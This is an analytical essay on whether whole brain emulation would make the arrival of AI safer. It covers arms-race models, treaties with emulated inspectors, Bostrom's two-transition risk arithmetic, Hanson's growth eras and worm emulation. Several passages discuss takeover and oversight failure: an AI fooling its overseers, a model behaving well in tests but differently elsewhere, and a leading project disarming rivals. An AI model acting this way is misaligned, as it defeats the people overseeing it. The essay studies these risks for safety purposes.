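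She was thinking of time for safety work, but the calculation is the same for any research. It overstates the progress if the researchers have to wait for computers or laboratory equipment that hasn't sped up. The table shows how many years of progress at human speed a team of the same size would make during a four-year lead.

| Speed of the emulations | No waiting | Waiting takes 1% of a human team's time | Waiting takes 10% of a human team's time |
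|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 20 years | 19 years | 14 years |
| 100 times human | 400 years | 201 years | 37 years |
| 1,000 times human | 4,000 years | 364 years | 40 years |

If 10% of research time is spent waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up, a thousandfold speed-up gives less than three times as much progress as a fivefold one. Forty years of extra progress would still be a huge lead in most fields, but it is a hundredth of what Salamon's figure suggests.

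Yudkowsky considered much shorter leads in "Total Nano Domination", a post that assumes factories can build almost anything from individual atoms, including extremely fast computers. In his scenario, one team gets emulations running at ten thousand times human speed a day before the others. Within an hour, about a year for the emulations, they might upgrade themselves to run ten times faster. Even after everyone has emulations, a team that keeps a 50% speed improvement to itself for fifty minutes gains about half a year of extra work, which it may use to find more improvements. Yudkowsky said he didn't really believe in this future, because he expected designed AI to come first. He used the scenario to argue that races become less stable when the racers can quickly turn each improvement into faster research.

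By the same calculation, slow emulations can shrink a lead. If the first emulations run at a hundredth of human speed, a year's lead gives them less than four days' worth of thinking, and Yudkowsky agreed that such slow emulations would bring no special advantage. Miller, in "Billion Dollar Bots", thought a slow start was likely. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion of computers for a thousand hours, enough to show that emulation works long before it is affordable. Its first emulation might think at a tenth of human speed.

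Hanson accepted much of this. He expected a fairly smooth transition if scanning and modelling were ready well before computers became cheap enough. But he thought that if a modelling breakthrough came last, when computers were already cheap, the group that made it could become enormously wealthy. The two sides therefore largely agree that a short lead matters most when there is a hardware overhang, but they disagree about what the leader would do with that lead.

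### Two militaries

The disadvantage of Miller's slow, expensive first emulation is that every government would know years in advance what was coming. Miller expected them to spend trillions on their own projects. He thought the American and Chinese militaries might then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

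Miller described only this ordering, so the numbers are illustrative. Suppose winning is worth 10 and a disaster is worth 0 to both sides. A country that races beats one that goes slowly, but its haste brings a 20% chance of disaster. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The middle column assumes losing is worth 2, because the winner can dictate terms. The last column assumes it is worth 8, because the loser can buy cheap emulations from the winner.

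| Choices | Expected payoffs if losing is worth 2 | Expected payoffs if losing is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 6 each | 9 each |
| One races | 8 for the racer, 1.6 for the other | 8 for the racer, 6.4 for the other |
| Both race | 4.8 each | 7.2 each |

The middle column shows Miller's dilemma. Racing raises a country's payoff from 6 to 8 if the other side goes slowly, and from 1.6 to 4.8 if the other side races. Both therefore race and end up with 4.8 instead of 6. Miller hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try and the Americans could be careful, but he doubted this would happen, given China's growth.

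The last column is closer to Hanson's view. In "Total Tech Wars", he argued that people can describe any new technology as a war that one side must win, and that a total war exists exactly when a substantial group believes in it. Like other big transitions, emulation would have big winners, but cheaper labour doesn't force rivals to fight over it. With these payoffs, a country that expects its rival to go slowly should do the same, since that gives it 9 rather than 8. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too. It is therefore stable for both countries to go slowly, but also for both to race because each fears the other will.

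Hanson's argument shows that a race isn't inevitable and that careless talk of war could help to start one, but not that losing would be worth 8. Shulman thought that a state able to disarm all the others safely would tend to do it, and that preventing this required either treaties with inspections or trust in the leader.

Yudkowsky sorted technologies into three groups by how easily a leader could come to dominate. In the first, nobody can dominate even if everyone keeps secrets. In the second, a leader can dominate only if the participants stop sharing, and he thought Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy could occur only in this group. In the third, one participant eventually makes a discovery that lets it take over even if everyone has shared until then. He put designed AI in the third group. Emulations seem to belong in the second, at least while their improvements are small and rivals can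 copy them. A world could therefore get through the arrival of emulations peacefully and still face a much harder contest over designed AI.

States run by copies might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines an attack that destroys an enemy completely but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might see it as a large round of routine deletions. However, the attacker would also lose nine-tenths of its computers, and replacing them would take more than three doublings of the remaining hardware. That would take under four months if hardware doubles every month, but if it doubles once a year, a third country has more than three years to get ahead. Deterrence would therefore weaken greatly only if hardware production had become very fast.

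### The arms-race models

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why a lead of a few months could be decisive. A lead of one weapons generation rarely allows a country to disarm a nuclear power, because slightly older weapons still deter. But if an intelligence explosion speeds up research enough, a rival that is months behind may have weapons that are many generations older.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race formally. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers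 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ/(e·n), or complete safety (s = 1) if that exceeds 1. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's choice depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to Δ below the leader's. The leader makes this just unattractive by choosing s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is well ahead can be careful and still win.

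The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ = 1. At that value, abandoning all precautions can make up for any difference in capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Teams know only their own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

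Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always reduces the danger and that having fewer teams usually does. Surprisingly, they also find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. If teams know only their own capabilities, the less capable ones take risks, and if they know everyone's, a leader takes risks when it sees a rival close behind.

The percentages aren't forecasts, since the model includes only one decision and its inputs are abstract. It also assumes that the first AI will be very powerful, so it can't be used to judge whether a local explosion is possible. But it helps to locate the disagreement between Hanson and Shulman, which is largely about e. If losers can buy what the winner has built, e is low and a race between two teams may not be very dangerous. If losers expect the winner to disarm them, e is close to 1.

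Emulations could affect several of these quantities at once. A leader that quickly multiplies its researchers increases Δ, which makes it safer if it knows it is ahead. Leaked designs create more teams and closer races. Spying on a rival might reassure a country with a long lead, but it would put more pressure on one that discovers the race is close.

### Treaties that emulations could enforce

Shulman and Armstrong thought countries had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, because merely developing such AI endangers everyone. But an AI treaty would be harder to enforce, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, while nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment. A country that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish.

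Emulated researchers would make cheating easier to hide, because a server farm full of them would look like any other. But Shulman proposes a form of inspection that only emulations could do. Each country would contribute loyal copies to joint teams, which would run inside a program whose code everyone could check. The teams could send only short, public messages, and the countries would regularly reset the teams to an earlier saved state. The teams could then inspect a country's most sensitive work and report a violation, but would not remember anything else they had seen.

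This is an ingenious answer to the usual objection that inspectors are spies. It works only if every country can verify the hardware the inspectors run on and all countries declare all their computers. Countries would also have to agree to inspections before one of them had a long lead, because a leader that expects to win has little reason to let inspectors in. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considers emulations and designed AI together, and starts from the concern that either could design its successors too fast for biological humans to deliberate or supervise. Emulated inspectors could at least work at the same speed as the researchers they were watching.

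## Risk analysis: is AI easier to control if emulations come first?

Emulated inspectors might help keep a designed AI doing what people want once it is more capable than humans, which is a harder job than enforcing a treaty. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether this control problem would be easier if emulations arrived first. He concludes that the arrival of AI would probably be less dangerous if it came after emulations, but that the arrival of emulations would carry risks too, so it is unclear whether the total risk would be lower.

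### What emulations would change about the arrival of AI

Bostrom expects a second transition, from emulations to AI, because mature AI would make emulations obsolete for everything except preserving individual people, while emulations could not make mature AI obsolete. He thinks this transition would be less explosive than one in a world without emulations, because AI would gain a smaller lead over emulations than over biological humans. Emulations would already run at digital speed and might far outnumber biological humans. The transition could still be very quick in calendar time, since emulations would also speed up AI research.

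A smaller gap between an AI and its overseers makes oversight easier. Suppose an AI produces a design that would take a thousand years of human work to check. A hundred human reviewers would need ten years, but a thousand emulations running at a thousand times human speed would need about nine hours. However, extra speed and copies don't help reviewers with an idea they could never understand. Bostrom gives the argument limited weight because the gap between emulations and AI could still be wide. He thinks emulations would have a clearer advantage if they were also smarter than most humans, which a project could arrange by scanning only very able people.

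Copies also add less independent judgment than the same number of unrelated reviewers. If three unrelated reviewers each independently miss a hidden fault 10% of the time, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. Three copies started from the same saved state and given the same evidence would probably make the same mistake, so all three would miss it about 10% of the time. Emulated overseers would therefore have to come from many templates, and the project would have to check whether it could trust each one.

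Bostrom's other argument is that emulations could have a long time to work on the control problem. If the first project to develop emulation is six months ahead and its emulations run at 100,000 times human speed, they have 50,000 subjective years, minus any time spent waiting for experiments. If the project uses its lead to form a singleton, it can give them as long as they need. Bostrom assumes that these first emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned about safety.

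These benefits are unlikely to occur together. A sudden emulation breakthrough on cheap hardware gives the leader months without competition but leaves everyone else very little time to adapt. If emulation arrives slowly, several projects may succeed at about the same time, and none of them could safely spend six months on control research while the others worked on AI.

### The arithmetic of two transitions

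If a is the risk of catastrophe in the emulation transition, and b is the risk in the AI transition for a world that has survived the first, the total risk is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Bostrom doesn't give probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that developing AI directly carries a 30% risk and the emulation transition carries 15%. The later transition to AI must then carry a risk below about 18% for emulation first to be safer. Emulations would therefore have to cut the risk from AI by about 41% to offset the risk they bring.

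The table shows the highest risk the later AI transition could carry before emulation first stopped being safer.

| Risk if AI comes directly | Emulation transition carries 5% | Emulation transition carries 15% | Emulation transition carries 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Never safer | Never safer |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | Never safer |
| 60% | 58% | 53% | 43% |
| 90% | 89% | 88% | 86% |

For emulation first to be worthwhile, emulations must remove a share of the AI risk at least equal to the odds of catastrophe in the emulation transition divided by the odds in a direct AI transition. If a direct AI transition carries a 90% risk of catastrophe, an emulation transition with a 15% risk is worthwhile if it removes only 2% of the AI risk. This is why Bostrom thinks emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage AI.

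He adds that the pessimism must allow for how much people or their institutions might have improved by the time AI arrives. This matters here because if designed AI had stalled or governments had held it back, people would have had extra years to work on control. If they used those years well, the direct route would be safer too, leaving less risk for emulations to remove.

The two risks also depend on each other. A world that survives the arrival of emulations may be cooperative, or it may be divided into states racing to build AI. Suppose the AI transition carries a 5% risk in the cooperative world and 35% in the divided one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the AI risk averages 20%, and the total risk from emulations and AI is 32%, slightly higher than the risk of developing AI directly. Emulation first is safer only if the chance of the cooperative world is above about 58%.

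A single feature of emulations can raise one of the two risks and lower the other. In his paper on superorganisms, Shulman argues that superorganisms' internal coordination could make them more likely to override human values but could also help solve global coordination problems. A group of loyal copies that takes over the world might prevent an AI race completely. Whether this is a success depends on the group's values, so a and b must include permanent bad government as well as extinction.

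### Whether the first transition would be mild

People who favour emulation usually expect it to be relatively safe because an emulated person would be familiar. Bostrom accepts that we know the strengths and weaknesses of human minds much better than those of a new AI. But we can't predict how an emulated engineer will respond to changes meant to make her smarter just from knowing what she can do today. Careful programmers could in principle design an AI whose response to changes is easier to predict, though large trained networks don't much resemble such an AI.

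An emulation is also far from guaranteed to inherit the scanned person's motives. In the article *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom thought it likely that a cruder technology would come before faithful emulation and produce a distorted, "human-ish" mind. In *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace notes that copying someone's values might require more detail than making a copy that can do useful work.

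Competition would make this difference dangerous. Customers would notice if an emulated accountant couldn't add, but they might not notice if she cared a little less about other people. A project that simplifies its emulations to cut costs, and tests mainly whether they still do their jobs, could remove some of their decency without knowing it. In an endnote, Bostrom suggests that a mind should count as an emulation only if it reproduces human values or the full range of human ways of thinking and evaluating. By that test, the simplified accountant might be a neuromorphic AI rather than an emulation.

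A perfect copy might not be safe either. Humans can be selfish and cruel, and nobody knows how even an exceptionally good person would behave after waking up in a computer, becoming much smarter, and getting a chance to take over the world.

The remaining hope is that emulations would change the world more slowly than AI. Bostrom sees two possible reasons for this. Emulations need more computing power than an efficient AI, so the available hardware would run fewer emulations than AIs. Emulations would also surpass humans by being faster and more numerous, whereas an AI might combine all the available computers into one much better mind.

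Grace doubts that the emulation transition would be slower, because she sees an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress. Progress could, for example, be abrupt if an almost correct emulation is worthless. If every version becomes confused after an hour, nobody can employ it, but once a single correction makes it stable, the project can fill all its hardware with skilled workers. Bostrom's distorted minds would make progress less abrupt if they could do some jobs before faithful emulations arrived, but the extra time to adapt would then come from putting large numbers of unreliable minds to work.

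Even a slow transition has a drawback, because it makes a world of many competing powers more likely, and Bostrom very much doubts that this would be desirable. Those powers would have to agree on how to handle AI, or each would have to build it while worrying about the others.

### Slow computers, tested institutions and saved states

Salamon was more hopeful, and thought a period of emulation would probably improve humanity's chances. One of her reasons drew on Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Because emulations speed up along with computers, the law would stop applying to them, and they would have more time to keep track of their AI experiments.

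In the conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) concluded that fast emulated researchers would have a reason to build AI by looking for deep theories instead of relying on brute force, because they would have much more thinking time for each unit of computing power. Bostrom would welcome this, because he worries that brute-force methods can succeed without anyone understanding the result.

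The benefit depends on how much computing each kind of research needs. Suppose control researchers spend 10% of their time waiting for computers, and researchers who make AI more capable spend half of theirs. If everyone thinks a thousand times faster, control research becomes about ten times faster and capability research only about twice as fast. But work on controlling trained networks also relies on experiments, and if it needs as many as capability research does, it gains no advantage. A rival with an enormous number of computers can also still develop AI by brute force.

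Salamon's second reason was that people could prepare for emulations in advance. Psychologists already know a lot about human behaviour, so a project could choose suitable candidates and design rules that reward honest work before it had scanned anyone. It would probably also have some warning that emulations were coming. Bostrom points out that emulation requires many laborious steps, such as building scanning facilities and modelling neurons, whereas somebody could make an unexpected conceptual breakthrough in AI.

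Once emulations existed, the project could test its institutions much more thoroughly than any government can today. It could start the same person from the same saved state a hundred times, offer her a different bribe each time, and see which safeguards worked. But a hundred refusals are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. If the project employed ten thousand copies, about 300 of them might accept a bribe. The emulations would also know that such tests were common, and might behave well only because they suspected one.

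Saved states would be useful for overseers as well as guards. An overseer could start every review with the same tested motives, so it would be harder for an AI to win her over gradually. But she would also forget small oddities from earlier reviews that together might reveal what the AI was doing. The project could keep notes for her, though it would then have to protect them from the AI.

Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent such arrangements. If emulations are conscious, the test subjects would be people, and the project would deceive them, erase their memories and end some of their lives. Laws against these practices would protect emulations but would also rule out some of the methods meant to make them safe.

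She also suggested that emulations might take a longer view because they could live indefinitely and would already have seen technology change the world. That seems plausible for wealthy emulations who own their hardware, but an emulation who expects a better template to replace her next month has little reason to worry about the distant future.

Salamon's abstract begins by reporting that, in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the "vast majority" of workshop participants believed that emulation would allow a safer route to human-level AI. She does not say how many people took part or how the question was worded. The participants were also an unusual group. Reason magazine reported from what seems to have been the same summit that Salamon opened it by warning that smarter minds might get rid of humans, and that Sandberg presented a technical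 plan for emulation.

The poll is therefore good evidence that emulation was a popular hope among people who already worried about AI, but very weak evidence that they were right to prefer it. Some may have preferred it mainly because they feared a sudden AI takeover and would have welcomed almost any alternative. They were also comparing emulation with AI as they imagined it in 2009, before large trained networks existed.

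### Would emulations be better overseers than AI?

Tomasik argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that even if AI improves gradually, people will eventually be unable to keep up and will have to hand control to faster emulations, trusted AI systems, or both. A risk analysis should therefore compare emulated overseers with AI overseers as well as human ones.

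*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of a plan to emulate humans before 2040, considers the case for emulations. A project could emulate AI safety researchers and run them faster, instead of trying to make them more productive. This resembles OpenAI's proposal to automate safety research with AI, but we might have better reason to trust an emulated person than a language model.

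By 2026 this advantage looked less certain. Engineers can examine the internal states of language models, test them at enormous scale and train them to behave differently, and many people work on this full-time. Nobody has comparable experience with emulations. An ordinary drug, a few nights without sleep or a small genetic difference can noticeably change a person's mood or judgment. If the rules for strengthening and weakening an emulation's connections are slightly wrong, the emulated person might seem normal on the first day and become a different person over the following months. A project could run an emulated safety researcher so fast that she lives through years of subjective time in less than a week, and she could change in this way before anyone outside the project had a chance to notice.

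An emulation is also a doubtful starting point for superintelligence. Making a person far smarter is a much bigger change than giving her a drug, and nobody would know exactly what the change had done to her values. If each of fifty enhancements has a 2% chance of altering her motives without anyone noticing, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. She could refuse to be enhanced, but less cautious projects would then build smarter minds than hers.

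These doubts don't show that an AI overseer is more trustworthy. Engineers can inspect a language model's internal states but may not understand what they mean, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. An emulation at least starts as a copy of someone who lived among other people and cared about some of them. I think the best argument for emulated overseers is that they would make different mistakes from AI ones. If an AI overseer and an emulated one each miss 10% of dangerous plans, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. This argument holds even if emulations aren't especially good and don't think as well as the AI they watch, but it fails if the AI has found a way to fool both overseers.

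### Whether to hurry emulation

Even if it would be safer for emulation to come first, trying to make that happen could backfire. Salamon listed hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the three main inputs to emulation, and noted that all three also speed up brain-like AI. She was least certain about this part of her argument.

Bostrom expects neuromorphic AI to be less safe, on average, than AI designed from first principles. As with an emulation, its builders could copy features of the brain without understanding how the whole system works, but the result wouldn't have human motives by default. Suppose neuromorphic AI carries a 40% risk and direct AI carries 30%, while a successful emulation programme carries 15% in the transition to emulations and 10% in the later transition to AI, or 23.5% in total. Pursuing emulation is then safer than building AI directly only if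 the chance that the programme produces neuromorphic AI instead is below about 39%.

Bostrom therefore thinks promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who is very pessimistic about humans solving the control problem and isn't too worried about neuromorphic AI, many competing powers or a second transition. This person would also expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default, and want superintelligence neither very early nor very late. In 2026, the expectation that they will arrive at about the same time is clearly wrong, since designed AI is so far ahead of emulation.

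Salamon mentioned another order of development that fits the present better. People might use a partly controlled AI to develop emulation, then use the emulations to build more advanced AI. The emulations could still serve as fast overseers for the most dangerous step, but people would first have to keep control of an AI capable enough to emulate a human brain.

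## Historical comparisons: growth transitions and technological leads

Hanson predicts from economic history that the world economy will probably speed up again, by a larger factor than most people would believe, and that no single project will end up with most of the gains. The first prediction makes very fast economic growth after emulation more plausible, while the second counts against a local explosion in that world.

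### Hanson's growth eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates. For the earliest periods, Hanson replaced these population estimates with newer ones that draw on genetics.

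In the simplest version, output is the sum of several activities, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing activity can exist long before it is large enough to notice, and a new era begins when it overtakes the others. Hanson chose the sizes and rates that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. He also tried a version with a parameter for how abruptly each era gives way to the next. The table shows the doubling times from his May 2000 revision.

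| Era | Simple sum | Adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Intermediate | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next, if the jump matches an earlier one | 2.6 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

The two versions fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but they allow very different futures. Hanson prefers the second because the 58-year era is hard to interpret and seems only to make the rise of industry gradual. His reason is sensible, but it rests more on his judgment about history than on the fit. In the abstract of the paper's December version, Hanson (2000) said that the data only weakly suggested a doubling time measured in days.

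Hanson tested both versions by refitting them to data up to 1900. The simple sum then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the other version predicted only 22-fold. Both have overshot since 2000. Their fitted values imply growth of about 2.4-fold and 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020).

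Roodman models the same history as one continuous curve, without separate eras. Without random shocks and depreciation, the growth rate in his model is s·y^B, where y is output and s and B are constants. Fitted to data since 10,000 BC, B is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The farming and industrial revolutions then look like small variations in a long acceleration. The curve becomes infinite in finite time, with a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he suggests that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth imply, and that output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

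Curves of this kind have a poor record of predicting dates. Hanson's best fit of such a curve reached infinity in 2004, and Roodman recalls a 1960 prediction by three researchers that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

### Would designed AI start another era?

On Roodman's curve, emulations and designed AI would both belong to one continuous acceleration, while Hanson's eras allow two separate jumps. In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson names AI as the most likely cause of the next transition, perhaps as emulations or in a more alien form. He adds that another transition might plausibly follow within a year or two.

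The emulation era's short duration follows from counting doublings. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counts nine in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. At one doubling a month, an emulation era of similar length would end within a year. Hanson estimates that AI would need another ten to twenty doublings after emulation, so it would arrive at about the end of that era or somewhat later.

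The article also says that each switch between eras took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. If that pattern held, a switch out of the emulation era would take less than a month. Hanson's own pattern thus gives the timescale in Shulman's challenge to him.

But designed AI could arrive when past transitions suggest a new growth era is due, yet not start one. Hanson argues that even writing and computers did not change the basic growth rate, and that only something that affects nearly the whole economy can. Emulation would change it by ending the shortage of skilled labour. Designed AI would arrive when labour was already cheap, so it would have to change the economy in some other way, such as by inventing new production methods much faster than emulations could. If it only replaced emulated clerks with cheaper software, it would be one more innovation within the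 emulation era.

Another jump of the usual size would cut an emulation economy's doubling time from a month to between three and twelve hours. Software might improve that fast, but it is hard to imagine factories doing so. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen within AI research without producing a new era in the growth statistics, at least at first. For early warning of a transition, Hanson suggests looking for small activities that already grow at the new rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. In an emulation economy, the equivalent warning would be AI research whose results doubled every few days while everything else took a month.

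### How much three jumps can tell

Hanson's preferred version bases its forecast on three earlier jumps, in which growth became about 160, 240 and 150 times faster. He calls the result "a remarkably precise estimate", but three similar numbers can easily give a false impression of precision. If the jumps, on a logarithmic scale, are random draws from one bell curve, the standard 95% range for the next doubling time is half a week to seven weeks.

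Even that range depends on counting the jump from the growth of animal brains to that of hunting populations, which compares the size of an organ with the size of an economy. Without that jump, two remain, and the range is about an hour and a half to seven years. The upper end would mean slightly slower growth than in the industrial era in the same model.

Yudkowsky objects that a trend may stop when its causes change. In his exchange with Hanson, reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he uses the example of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. The human engineers behind that improvement had neurons that ran at the same speed throughout. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, though he would not try to say by how much. When asked, Hanson put the chance that his own series would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

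*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* illustrates the point with the example of a nuclear bomb dropped on New York. It argues that people estimating the deaths would first work out what the bomb does, and only then decide whether economic trends were relevant, rather than start from how quickly economic eras usually change. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic called trend-based estimates arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating rates.

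The reply is fair about the size of the speed-up, because a mechanism can make a speed-up very likely and still leave its size uncertain by a factor of a hundred. But emulation changes the speed and number of researchers, which no earlier transition did directly, so the earlier jumps in growth are weak evidence about how fast the next one would be, though better evidence that a large jump is possible. The argument that copying workers raises growth doesn't depend on these jumps, because it follows from ordinary growth theory.

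### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky considers the human brain the best precedent for an intelligence explosion. Evolution made fairly small changes to an ape brain and produced a species that chimpanzees can't compete with. He describes a cascade in which modelling other minds may have helped with self-modelling, then language, then politics, with each step making the next more valuable. A designed AI might likewise pass a point after which small improvements have huge effects.

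Hanson's explanation is that humans shared culture and chimpanzees couldn't copy it. This still leaves a threshold like Yudkowsky's, but at an earlier point, because some change in the brain had to make human culture possible. However, emulations would have the capacity for culture from the start, as would a designed AI that could read what they wrote, so a second jump would need a different cause. The human victory was also decisive but slow. By Hanson's figures, hunting populations took more than 200,000 years to double.

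In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from June 2008, Hanson gives three reasons why early adopters have gained less from each new era:

- Each doubling contains fewer generations in which one lineage can displace another. With 25 years to a generation, a hunting-era doubling contained about 9,000, a farming-era doubling 36, and an industrial one less than one.
- People have become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread without its inventors replacing everyone else.
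- Economies depend on each other over larger areas. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders.

Emulation would reverse the first trend. If a project can train a new template in five hours, it can produce more than a hundred generations in a month. Hanson admits that this reason is sensitive to generation times and considers the other two more robust.

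Software projects don't fit the chimpanzee pattern well, because engineers read their rivals' papers, hire their staff and try their products. A commenter on Hanson's post replied that AI code on a private server is much harder to reverse-engineer than a farming method or an industrial machine. That is true, but a rival with enough hardware could steal an emulation or trained network and run it the same day, without reverse-engineering it. Chimpanzees had no comparable way to acquire the abilities of a human brain.

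Hanson's example of a software project that might have pulled far ahead of its rivals is Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thinks that whether a project pulls ahead depends on how quickly its output feeds back into the project itself. A better mouse did not improve the brains of Engelbart's engineers. An emulation project would have more of that feedback, and millions of emulated engineers would themselves be a large community. Engelbart's failure therefore counts against a small project much more than against one of the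 size Shulman had in mind.

### Sudden jumps in single technologies

According to the research group AI Impacts, Hanson said his view of intelligence could be changed by examples of big, lumpy innovations or by evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. The group has also run the largest search for such innovations. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggested examples of abrupt technological change, many from personal contacts and questions on Facebook and Quora, then looked for measurements of progress before and after each event.

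AI Impacts measures a jump in technological progress by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to get as far. If a measure had been doubling every ten years and one invention raised it about a thousandfold, the jump would be worth a century. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the group examined 37 trends and found ten jumps that were clearly worth more than a century. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, lists another 53 that were smaller or less certain. Among the smaller ones, Grace counts five clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

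These counts show that large jumps happen, but not how likely a given technology is to have one, because AI Impacts mostly investigated cases that already looked abrupt. The result can also depend on the assumed trend. For the Royal Navy's largest warships, AI Impacts treated earlier progress as linear or exponential and found eleven jumps by one measure of size and six by another, each equal to ten to a hundred years of progress on the earlier trend. When it assumed hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises, it found no jumps of more than ten years.

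A jump in one measurement is much narrower than a jump in general ability. The steamship Great Eastern represented around 400 years of progress in ship size, but it failed commercially. To change Hanson's mind about designed AI, a jump would have to be in something closer to research ability.

### How long leads last

A large jump in technology doesn't guarantee a long lead. Nuclear weapons made explosives more effective by an amount equal to about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, according to an AI Impacts estimate in Discover. Yet the American monopoly lasted only four years. The Soviet Union learned from its spies, and it also knew from August 1945 that a bomb would work, which no government could have known before one was tested.

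Britain's lead in industry lasted longer, but the world economy also grew more slowly then. Hanson's simple sum gives a 58-year doubling time for world output during much of that period, so even a fifty-year lead would have been less than one doubling.

Present AI offers the closest comparison, because some developers let anyone download their models while others keep theirs on their own servers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. An earlier estimate was three months. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of furniture assembly. The lag was also longer in the past. By the measure in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, downloadable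 models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

Four months is about 17 weeks. In that time, a project that doubles its capacity weekly could easily overtake the world if it started with a tenth of the world's capacity, but would fall slightly short if it started with a millionth.

Leads might also shrink as everything else speeds up. Hanson suggests that a first mover's advantage could last for a fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time. The American nuclear monopoly lasted for about a quarter of a 15-year doubling. If the economy doubled every month, a lead of the same proportion would last about eight days, and a four-month lead would shrink to sixteen hours. This assumes that the followers also have fast emulated researchers and can see what they need to copy.

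Epoch's open-model figures measure how quickly others catch up with companies that sell access to their best systems. Competitors can study the outputs of those systems and know which goals are achievable. A secret project would give them neither advantage, so its lead could easily exceed four months.

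## Laboratory and engineering evidence: how near emulation is and what it would cost

A project to emulate a human brain would be hard to hide. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that mapping the wiring of one brain would take facilities the size of a modern chip factory, with thousands of microscopes running in parallel. Nobody has built such a facility, and researchers haven't yet emulated even a worm with 300 neurons.

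### Worms and flies

Biologists published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986 after fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed images with coloured pens. Researchers have now mapped about ten individual worms. If emulation required only a wiring diagram, someone would probably have emulated the worm long ago.

The best models of the C. elegans nervous system still reproduce only a small part of what it does. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a virtual body, which wriggles towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its builders checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, estimated the rest by grouping similar neurons, and adjusted the connections until the overall activity looked right. Simeon's team trained ordinary neural networks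 on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

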